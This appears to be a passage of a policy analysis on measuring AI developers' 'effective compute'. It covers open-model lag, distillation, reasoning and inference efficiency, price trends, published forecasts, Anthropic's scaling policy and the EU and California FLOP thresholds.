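The chips could have performed about 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in those hours at peak 16-bit speed, so utilisation was about 33 percent. The run cost $5.6 million at DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 per chip-hour. That sum excludes R1's later training and the experiments that preceded V3, although it became famous as the price of matching America's best models.

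Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and speculatively guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If the two models performed equally well, R1 would be ten times as efficient. Assuming equal performance favors R1, however. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a test called WeirdML, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it did not fully catch up.

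Some of the tenfold difference comes from general improvement in methods over time. The guess for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, which came out about eight months before R1. If methods everywhere improved 10× a year, eight months of progress accounts for a factor of 4.6 and leaves a factor of about 2 unexplained. If they improved 3× a year, it accounts for a factor of 2.1 and leaves about 5. DeepSeek's own engineering, distillation and errors in the guess for o1 together have to account for the remaining factor of 2 to 5.

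When R1 appeared, many people took it as evidence that American export controls had failed, because a developer with fewer chips had come close to the leader. Just Security argued a year later that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Both views can be partly right. V3's low compute is compatible with excellent engineering, and MLA and GRPO are real inventions that others can test. But the FLOP count doesn't measure how much R1 learned from other companies' models. R1 shows that a follower could get close with much less compute after the leader had gone first, but not that DeepSeek could have gone first itself.

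### How far behind open models are

Most measurements of lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, since outsiders can test both. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates, most of them based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag on computer-security tasks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

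| Source and date | What it tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability (ECI) | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability (ECI) | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6–10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
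| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it used few of them. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag.

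The general lag of four months depends on how an analyst decides that two models match. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The choice of tests also matters. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, although outside companies that run open models for private tests may run them badly and make the gap look larger.

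All these figures measure the backward-looking gap, which is the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach today's best model. The two can differ widely after a sudden advance. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model 3.4 months older. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

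### Separating capability lag from software lag

In the example with three developers, the medium developer matches each of the large developer's models a year later only because it has a tenth of the compute. Both use the same methods at every date, so the medium developer's software lag is zero even though its capability lag is a year.

An analyst who mistook that year for a software lag would treat the medium developer's methods as ten times less efficient. The chip count already includes a tenfold gap, so the two developers would seem to differ by 100 to 1 in effective compute. The medium developer's share of their combined total would fall from 9 percent to 1 percent. This mistake is easy to make because outsiders can look up capability lags but have to estimate software lags.

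To separate the two, an analyst needs a pair of models with similar performance and known training compute. Let L be the delay between them in years, R the leader's training compute divided by the follower's, and g the factor by which the leader's methods improve each year. The follower got the same result with 1/R of the compute, so its methods are R times as efficient as those the leader used L years earlier. The leader's methods have since improved by g^L. On the date of the follower's model,

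follower's efficiency ÷ leader's efficiency = R / g^L

software lag = L − ln R / ln g

In the example, R and g are both 10 and L is 1, so the two are equally efficient and the software lag is zero. A negative lag means the follower is ahead.

R has to come from the training compute of the two matched models, not from the developers' chip counts on a single date. Suppose both developers also increase their training compute fourfold each year. The medium developer then matches the large one's models after seven and a half months instead of a year, using about a quarter of the compute the large one used. Using the tenfold gap in chips as R would wrongly suggest that the medium developer had better methods.

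Epoch AI publishes training compute for a few pairs of this kind. The table assumes 10× progress a year, Epoch AI's best guess.

| | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) against Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Kimi K2.5 against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI scores, follower and leader | 142.2 and 142.0 | 148.2 and 150.0 |
| Delay between the two models | 3.1 months | 5.7 months |
| Leader's compute ÷ follower's | 8.3 | 11.4 |
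| Leader's progress during the delay | 1.8× | 3.0× |
| Follower's efficiency ÷ leader's | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Software lag | −7.9 months | −7.0 months |

Both Chinese developers released their models later than the leader, yet both appear about four times as efficient. This estimate ranges from about two to eight times as efficient across Epoch AI's range for yearly progress, 2× to 50×.

This probably overstates the followers' efficiency. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly lower than GPT-5, and followers may tune their models more heavily to benchmarks. The pairs also use some of the best Chinese models rather than typical ones. Most importantly, the ratio includes whatever the followers gained from distillation. If distillation cut the compute they needed by a factor of four, their own methods would be about as efficient as the leaders'.

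For a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips, these choices matter more than most errors in counting the chips. Its estimated share of their combined compute is 9 percent in raw FLOP, 28 percent with the apparent multiplier of 3.8, and 3 percent if an analyst misreads the 5.7-month capability lag as a software lag.

### What released models hide

Published lags start from the date a leader releases a model, and a leader may finish it long before then. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably completed o1 some time before announcing it. If a leader waits three months and the follower releases its model immediately, a published lag of four months means a real lag of seven. If both wait equally long, the published lag equals the real one.

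A leader may also sell its best model only to selected customers, or use it only for its own research. Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei could still be right, because general benchmarks can miss a gap in one field. He can also see Anthropic's unreleased models, though he has a commercial interest in describing a lead.

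Secrecy also affects the efficiency ratio. The method above measures the leader's efficiency from a released model and assumes steady progress afterwards. If OpenAI already had methods twice as efficient as GPT-5's when it released GPT-5, Moonshot's apparent advantage would fall from 3.8 to 1.9. Outsiders can't easily check for unreleased methods, so a ratio based on public models is best treated as an upper estimate of the follower's relative efficiency.

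### Do gains spread fast enough?

Efficiency gains probably spread quickly among the leading American laboratories. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in November 2025. OpenAI reached that level 23 days later and Anthropic within 12 weeks, and the uncertainty ranges of the three scores overlap. These are capability lags, and they can't be converted into software lags because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute most of the models took. But the companies have similar numbers of chips, hire from the same pool of people and keep overtaking one another. If software efficiency grows 10× a year, a software lag of two months would turn an equal split of effective compute into 59 to 41, a shift smaller than the uncertainty in many of the chip counts.

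Epoch AI also concludes that compute is the most important factor for developers with far fewer chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI doubts that invention, imitation and distillation together can make up for a tenfold gap, partly because leaders can copy followers too. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't replaced their own research.

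The same short lags are also the basis for the opposing case, that raw compute share understates what trailing developers have achieved. If training compute stays constant and efficiency grows 10× a year, a developer with a tenth of the compute and equal methods should trail by about a year. Published lags are shorter, at three to seven months. Growth in leaders' training compute would shorten the expected lag too, but the matched pairs still leave a factor of about four unexplained.

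A gain can also spread quickly without ending the leader's advantage. If every invention takes six months to reach rivals and the leader keeps producing new ones, the leader stays six months ahead. An analyst should therefore not drop the efficiency correction merely because last year's methods are now public. The correction should reflect the gains that rivals still lack at the date of the estimate.

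How fast efficiency gains reach developers that rely on distillation also depends on which models leaders sell access to. A developer that can train on the outputs of a rival's newest model may perform far above its share of raw FLOP. If the rival withholds that model, the follower's efficiency multiplier falls toward what it can achieve alone, and its share of raw FLOP becomes a better guide to its capacity to train its next model.

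## Adding post-training and the running of models

The 6ND rule measures the compute used in pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Until 2024, that was nearly all of a model's training compute. Most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Then OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. The model did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on science questions and competition mathematics, though its training probably took less than 20 percent more compute than GPT-4o's.

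### What reasoning was worth

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated this gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning would need to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it would need about nine times GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Other pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, gave gains of 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×.

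About half of the gain, on a log scale, came from the extra training and half from thinking longer when answering, so each was worth a little over 3× in pre-training compute. But Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens when it used extended thinking. A developer pays for training once but for those tokens with every answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that having more users therefore doesn't spread the cost of the tokens.

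Thinking soon uses more compute than it saves in pre-training. If a model with 100 billion parameters writes answers of 500 tokens, thinking that makes them 15 times as long adds 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer. If the model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, getting the same benefit from 3.2 times as much pre-training would take another 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming that the developer adds data and keeps the model the same size. Thinking would use more compute than that after about 9 billion answers. Epoch AI guesses that ChatGPT has close to a billion weekly users, so a service of that size would reach this total after about nine answers per user.

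Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. They had few models and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. Their curve may also make the gain look too small, because later GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute.

The gain also depends heavily on the task. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mathematics test as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning barely helped on GeoBench, which asks where someone took a photograph. Suppose two developers have equal hardware but only one has reasoning models. If reasoning gave a 10× gain in mathematics and none in locating photographs, that developer would have 91 percent of their combined effective compute for mathematics but only 50 percent for locating photographs.

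Nobody has a well-supported yearly rate for post-training gains, and a single step of 10× doesn't provide one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, uses 3× a year. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic calls this an "informal estimate" and gives no reasons for it. Davidson and colleagues usually found gains of 5× to 30× for individual techniques, but we can't turn those into a rate without knowing how often such techniques appear and how well they combine. Researchers can't fit a trend as they do for pre-training, because developers publish too little about the compute they use after the main run.

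An analyst also has to avoid counting post-training gains twice. The 2024 scaling-law estimate by Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training, so a separate factor for post-training can be added to it. The later estimates by Scher, by Whitfill and colleagues, and in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* already include some post-training gains because they use the scores of finished models.

Post-training gains may depend on scale too. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2. It also cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve. A factor OpenAI achieved with GPT-4o may therefore be wrong for a developer with much smaller models.

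### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Post-training explains why OpenAI could make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers, GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could produce an equally good model from $20 million of pre-training. Tripling post-training would then cost another $4 million and help at least as much as tripling pre-training, which would cost another $400 million for a model of GPT-4.5's size.

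If two developers had trained those two models, the first developer would have 90 percent of their combined training compute but no advantage in performance. Ranking the actual models by training FLOP would be even more misleading, because it would put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, which does better at many useful tasks such as coding and search.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments, since a larger model is slower and more expensive to run through training tasks. Competition made waiting costly. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

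Transformer also calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern of earlier GPT generations. OpenAI had about 380,000 H100e at the end of 2024. At 35 percent utilisation, that run would have occupied all of them for nearly three months, leaving none for users or experiments.

Although the final run was smaller, OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

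Other developers' models show the same weak link between size and rank. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, which compounds to 56-fold over that period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, one of the larger models, didn't clearly outperform competitors' best models.

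This mismatch may have been temporary. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1 percent of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. After that, post-training compute can grow only as fast as the developer's total compute, and another large gain requires a larger training budget. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. If developers return to larger runs, training FLOP will again be a better guide to which model is best.

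### How many copies the chips can run

Training efficiency determines how good a model a developer can build. Inference efficiency determines how much work the developer can get from a finished model:

copies running = available compute ÷ compute per copy

Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and each copy writes 50 tokens a second. Each copy then needs 2 × 10¹¹ × 50, or 10¹³, operations a second. An H100 working at 10 percent of its peak 16-bit speed can run about ten copies, so a developer with 100,000 H100s can run about 1 million copies. If engineers halve the compute per copy, the same chips can run about 2 million.

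Memory complicates the division. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* treats each step as taking as long as the slower of two operations, doing the arithmetic and loading data from memory. If loading takes 20 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 8, halving the arithmetic adds no copies.

The compute needed per copy also varies widely between models. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports Jason Li's estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once if they were based on frontier models, or billions if they were based on efficient open models. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a data-analysis task cost $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with a GLM model, at the prices listed on 6 October 2026. If prices were proportional to compute, the chips needed for one Astra agent could run about 150 GLM agents, though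 not necessarily at the same quality.

More efficient inference can favour whoever has the most chips. A developer needs to train a model only once, and a rival may be able to replicate it, but every running copy needs hardware. Suppose two developers have equally good models, and one can run 4 million copies while the other can run 1 million. If both halve the compute per copy, they can run 8 million and 2 million. The larger developer still has 80 percent of the copies, but its lead has grown from 3 million to 6 million.

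Whether the larger lead matters depends on the work. Only the larger developer can now attempt a project that needs 5 million copies, but after the efficiency gain the smaller developer can also attempt one that needs 2 million.

A large number of copies also can't make up for a task that the model is unable to do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a research organisation in which AI can do a fraction α of the tasks and people must do the rest. The tasks depend on each other, so research slows down when any of them falls behind. Even with unlimited copies, research output can't exceed

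L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the output of the human researchers alone and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, unlimited copies could raise output about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 60-fold if it can do 80 percent.

In the same model with a limited number of copies, extra chips can add little to research output. If AI can do half the tasks and the copies supply ten times as much labour as the human researchers, doubling the copies raises output by only 11 percent. Keeping the original number of copies but improving the AI until it can do 80 percent of the tasks more than doubles output. A developer with better AI can therefore get more research done than a rival with twice as many copies of a weaker one.

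Tadepalli's model doesn't include the effort of coordinating the copies. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* summarises a July 2026 report that adds this limit, because someone has to divide the work among millions of virtual researchers and combine the results. Both limits reduce the value of a very large share of inference compute. They matter less for work that splits into independent pieces, such as answering customers' questions.

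Inference efficiency also affects training, because a developer that runs its models more efficiently can use the same chips to generate more of the attempts that reinforcement learning requires.

### What prices show

Developers rarely publish how much compute an answer takes, so researchers use prices as a substitute. An early approach was to track the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a given benchmark score. A 2025 Epoch AI study found that this price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score (reported in Zhu, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence*).

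Token prices are a poor measure of what an answer costs when newer models write far more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a whole test. It found that the price of a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models with the best combinations of price and performance.

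| Source | What stays fixed | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 study by Epoch AI | Score, using price per token | from April 2023 | 9–900× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score, using the price of a whole test | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5–10× |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Performance, using the cost of completing tasks | from 2023 | 13× |
| Zhu | Capability, using price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× (1.1–2.4×) |
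| Zhu | Capability, using price per completed task | months with usable data | no clear fall |

Zhu's rate is lower partly because it describes all the models on sale, while the other studies mostly follow the cheapest ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because when Zhu followed the cheapest model above a capability threshold, the price per token still fell only 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year. The period probably matters too, since Zhu's central estimate shows no decline from January to July 2026. So does the level of performance, since Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold yearly fall for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond and a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest.

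Zhu's result for completed tasks is weak evidence against Epoch AI's 13×. It applies token counts from a single measurement in July or August 2026 to all earlier months, and it covers only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data. Zhu accepts that the result can't test Epoch AI's larger figure.

While a fixed level of performance became cheaper, the best performance became more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The two trends are compatible. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the best result costs ten times as much.

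Redwood Research argues that rising bills mostly reflect longer tasks. It estimates that for the longest tasks AI can complete half the time, using AI costs about 3 percent as much as using a human. Longer tasks may explain the rising bills for agents doing software work, but they don't explain the rise that Gundlach and colleagues measured, because their test questions stayed the same.

Even a well-measured price is an imperfect stand-in for efficiency. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a million tokens that cost it $4 to produce. A competitor could force the price down to $5 while the compute per token stays the same, or engineers could halve the compute while the developer keeps charging $10. List prices also leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate, and a developer may sell at a loss to win users.

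Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove these effects by looking at open-weight models, which any company can run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. The price of reaching a given score on a mathematics test fell 11.7-fold a year across all models and 4.7-fold across open ones. They attribute the difference to competition, although closed models may also have improved faster. Dividing the open-model figure by 1.4, the yearly improvement in hardware prices, they estimate that software made inference about 3 times as efficient each year.

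The 3× estimate comes from open models that beat earlier ones on price or score. When every open model is included, the hardware-adjusted gain on GPQA Diamond disappears, with a central estimate of 0.85× a year. The 3× is therefore more useful as an estimate of what careful buyers can get than as a rate for every developer.

### Separate figures for training and running

A developer can be efficient at training and inefficient at running its models. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, was far cheaper to train than the older model it outperformed, but costs more to run. An analyst therefore needs a second figure for inference:

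effective inference compute = raw inference compute × reference model's compute per task ÷ developer's compute per task

Both models have to do the task equally well. If the reference model can't do it at all, the figure is undefined, just as a data multiplier is undefined when no amount of public text would be enough.

Suppose developer A has four times as many chips as developer B, and both use the same fraction for training. B's training methods are twice as efficient as A's, but its models need three times as much compute per task. A then has 80 percent of their combined raw compute, 67 percent of their effective training compute and 92 percent of their effective inference compute. An average of the last two figures would not measure either what A can build or how much work its models can do.

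The share of effective training compute helps show who could build the most capable model next, and so who might gain an ability that nobody else has. The share of effective inference compute helps show who could do the most work with models of a given quality, such as selling services, running cyber operations or automating research. The inference share matters more if rivals can copy or download the best model. If one developer keeps a much better model to itself, its training advantage may matter more than a rival's ability to run more copies of a weaker one.

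Training and running models also use the same chips, so an analyst can calculate what a developer could do by using all its chips for either one, but can't assume that it will do both at that scale at once.

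## Conversions already published and the rules that use them

Forecasters made most of the published conversions to effective compute, usually to estimate how fast AI would improve. Most of these conversions apply the same efficiency rate to every developer, so each developer's share of effective compute is the same as its share by chip count.

### Counting orders of magnitude

In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized adding up AI progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

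*Summary of Situational Awareness* puts GPT-2's training compute at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4's at between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵, an increase of 3.3 to 4 orders of magnitude. Better algorithms added another 1 to 2 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Aschenbrenner kept a separate category, "unhobbling", for changes such as turning a text predictor into a chatbot or an agent.

Aschenbrenner assumed that compute and algorithms would each contribute half an order of magnitude of growth a year through 2027. Each contribution is a factor of about 3.2, so together they give tenfold growth a year before any unhobbling. He based the rate for algorithms mainly on image recognition between 2012 and 2021, because there was less data on language models.

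The assumption about algorithms has held up better than the one about compute. The assumed gain from algorithms, a factor of 3.2 a year, is close to the 2.7 that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models and within Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50. If training compute had grown by half an order of magnitude a year, it would have reached 18 times GPT-4's after two and a half years, but most of the best models of that period used less than three times as much as GPT-4.

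Aschenbrenner's count follows the frontier as a whole and has no term for differences between developers. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an earlier forecasting tool, has no such term either. Its baseline rate is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5×, again taken from image recognition, with an 80 percent interval of about 1.8× to 6×. A second parameter adjusts the rate in case progress toward transformative AI is faster or slower than in image recognition, but the adjusted rate still applies to every developer.

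### What AI 2027 assumed

*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research. One of its supplements, Dean's *Compute Forecast*, projects how many chips each company will have. It projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5-fold, so the leader's compute will grow about 3.4-fold a year. If OpenAI is the leader, it would use 20 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, compared with 16 percent for Google's frontier work and 11 percent for Anthropic. China's total share would stay near 13 percent, but the part it uses for frontier AI would rise from 2 to 12 percent of the world's compute. These shares measure raw compute, with no efficiency multiplier.

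The hardware forecast has been close so far. Dean expected a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated 20 million. Dean also predicted that the leading company would have 9 percent of the world's compute around that date, which matches OpenAI's share in Epoch AI's figures.

The forecast of training runs has been less accurate. Dean predicted that the leading company would finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025 and one of 4 × 10²⁷ by February 2026, assuming that training runs take 40 percent of its compute. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so an accurate chip count can still lead to a poor estimate of the largest run.

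AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* measures the speed of efficiency gains with a "progress multiplier", which is how much faster algorithms improve with AI's help than with human researchers alone. The forecast assumes no growth in training compute. Dean's supplement sets the multiplier at 4 for the first quarter of 2027, then at 10, 50 and 2,000 in the following quarters.

A multiplier on research speed can change shares very quickly if only one company has it. At a multiplier of 4, that company makes a year's progress in three months and gains nine months on a rival without it. If human researchers alone would improve efficiency 10× a year, a nine-month gain is a 5.6× efficiency advantage. Two companies that started with equal hardware and methods would go from 50:50 to 85:15 in one quarter. The scenario puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but this is a capability lag, and the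 scenario doesn't convert it into an efficiency figure for each company.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that a company going as fast as possible would gain about six orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year after AI fully automates its research. If a rival's methods improved only tenfold in that year, the rival would end up with 0.1 percent of their combined effective compute, even with 100 times as many chips. Chip counts would then hardly affect each company's share, and the whole estimate would depend on a guess about one company's research.

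No published conversion seems to multiply each laboratory's or country's chips by its own efficiency figure. Mertens and colleagues come closest with their separate factors for developers, but they estimated those factors from released models and didn't apply them to anyone's stock of chips.

### Anthropic's testing rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required full testing for dangerous capabilities once a model was "notably more capable" than the last model tested. A model met this standard after either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

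Anthropic planned to measure the rise in effective compute during pre-training, on a weighted mix of datasets such as coding and science. A developer can do this much more easily than an outsider because it has its own scaling curves and needs no information about its rivals. Even so, Anthropic called the measurement "an open research question". It counted post-training improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for them.

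The two conditions would probably have been met at similar intervals. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold a year and quadruples in about seven and a half months. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency tenfold, effective compute quadruples in about four and a half months.

A critic quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether either condition applied. The critic wanted a firm commitment to full testing at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that they didn't understand the objection. The critic had a point, because a fourfold rise in effective compute can't trigger full testing until someone measures it.

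Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has no such rule. Under it, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed, but the policy does not define that phrase numerically. A footnote about AI that automates research uses a measure similar to effective compute. In the footnote's example, normal progress in a year is 3× in compute and 3× in efficiency, and doubling the pace would mean an 81× "effective scaleup" in a year instead of 9×.

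### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers have set their thresholds in raw FLOP. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and therefore to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or attack. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

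The EU count is meant to include fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent, and about 14 percent in the largest language-model case they knew of. That reason has weakened as reinforcement learning has taken a larger share of training compute.

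Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that in July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months.

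The figure has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, which is the opposite of what France and Germany asked for. If 10²⁵ FLOP marked the right level of capability in 2023 and efficiency has grown threefold a year, a developer could reach that level in 2026 with about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. But a lower threshold would cover many more models, and the number above the current one is already growing quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Regulators have to keep lowering the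 threshold if they want to catch every model above a fixed level of capability, but keep raising it if they want to watch only the leading models. Heim and Koessler add that a higher threshold also makes sense if the models it covers turn out to pose little risk.

### Raw FLOP and its critics

Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute is a better proxy for risk than raw FLOP, but consider it much harder to measure. A developer can estimate raw FLOP before training starts, and a cloud company can verify the count without learning the developer's methods. A developer that cuts its compute to stay below a threshold will usually get a weaker model. Small disagreements about how to count FLOP don't matter much, since a factor-of-two error equals six months' growth when training compute grows fourfold a year.

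An effective-compute threshold would be much more open to dispute than a raw-FLOP one. If efficiency grows 2× a year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP two years after the reference date has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴, well below the EU's figure. At 50× a year, it has 2.5 × 10²⁷, or 250 times the EU's figure. Both rates are within Epoch AI's range, and the developer would have a strong incentive to argue for the lower one.

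The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so fixed thresholds will probably fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes up this criticism and lists ways for a capable model to stay below a threshold. Its developer can distil a stronger model, fine-tune an existing one for less than 1 percent of the original compute, or spend more compute when the model answers. For example, by Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 with less than half the compute of the EU threshold, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which lacks o1's kind of reasoning, used nearly four times the threshold.

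Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands what a threshold is for. They want it to select models for a closer look, after which capability tests determine what safeguards each model needs. This answer works well for a harmless model above the threshold, whose developer has to do little more than some extra testing, but less well for a dangerous model below it, which may never get the closer look. The EU partly addresses this gap, because the Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10²⁵ FLOP.

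Inference is the hardest part of the criticism to answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the threshold could match one above it if its user runs it with enough compute. These gains level off until engineers find better ways to use the extra compute, and a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. But a threshold that included inference would depend on how each customer uses the model, so a regulator couldn't tell before release whether a model exceeded it.

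### Correcting a threshold and correcting a share

A compute threshold is meant to catch models at a certain level of capability, so an efficiency gain that everyone shares reduces the FLOP needed to reach that level by the full factor of the gain. The same gain leaves each developer's share of effective compute unchanged, because it multiplies everyone's compute equally. In the table, a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the level that worries regulators, and one developer has 20 percent of all raw compute.

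| Change in methods | FLOP needed to reach the level | Developer's effective share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 20% |
| Everyone's become 10 times as efficient | 10²⁴ | 20% |
| Only this developer's become 3 times as efficient | 3.3 × 10²⁴ for this developer, 10²⁵ for the rest | 43% |

Most of the published studies estimate the common rate of progress since a fixed date. A regulator needs that rate to correct a threshold, but an analyst needs the differences between developers on a single date to correct a share.

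A regulator could set a separate threshold for each developer, but would then have to estimate how good each developer's secret methods are. A developer that made its methods look worse than they are would get a higher limit.

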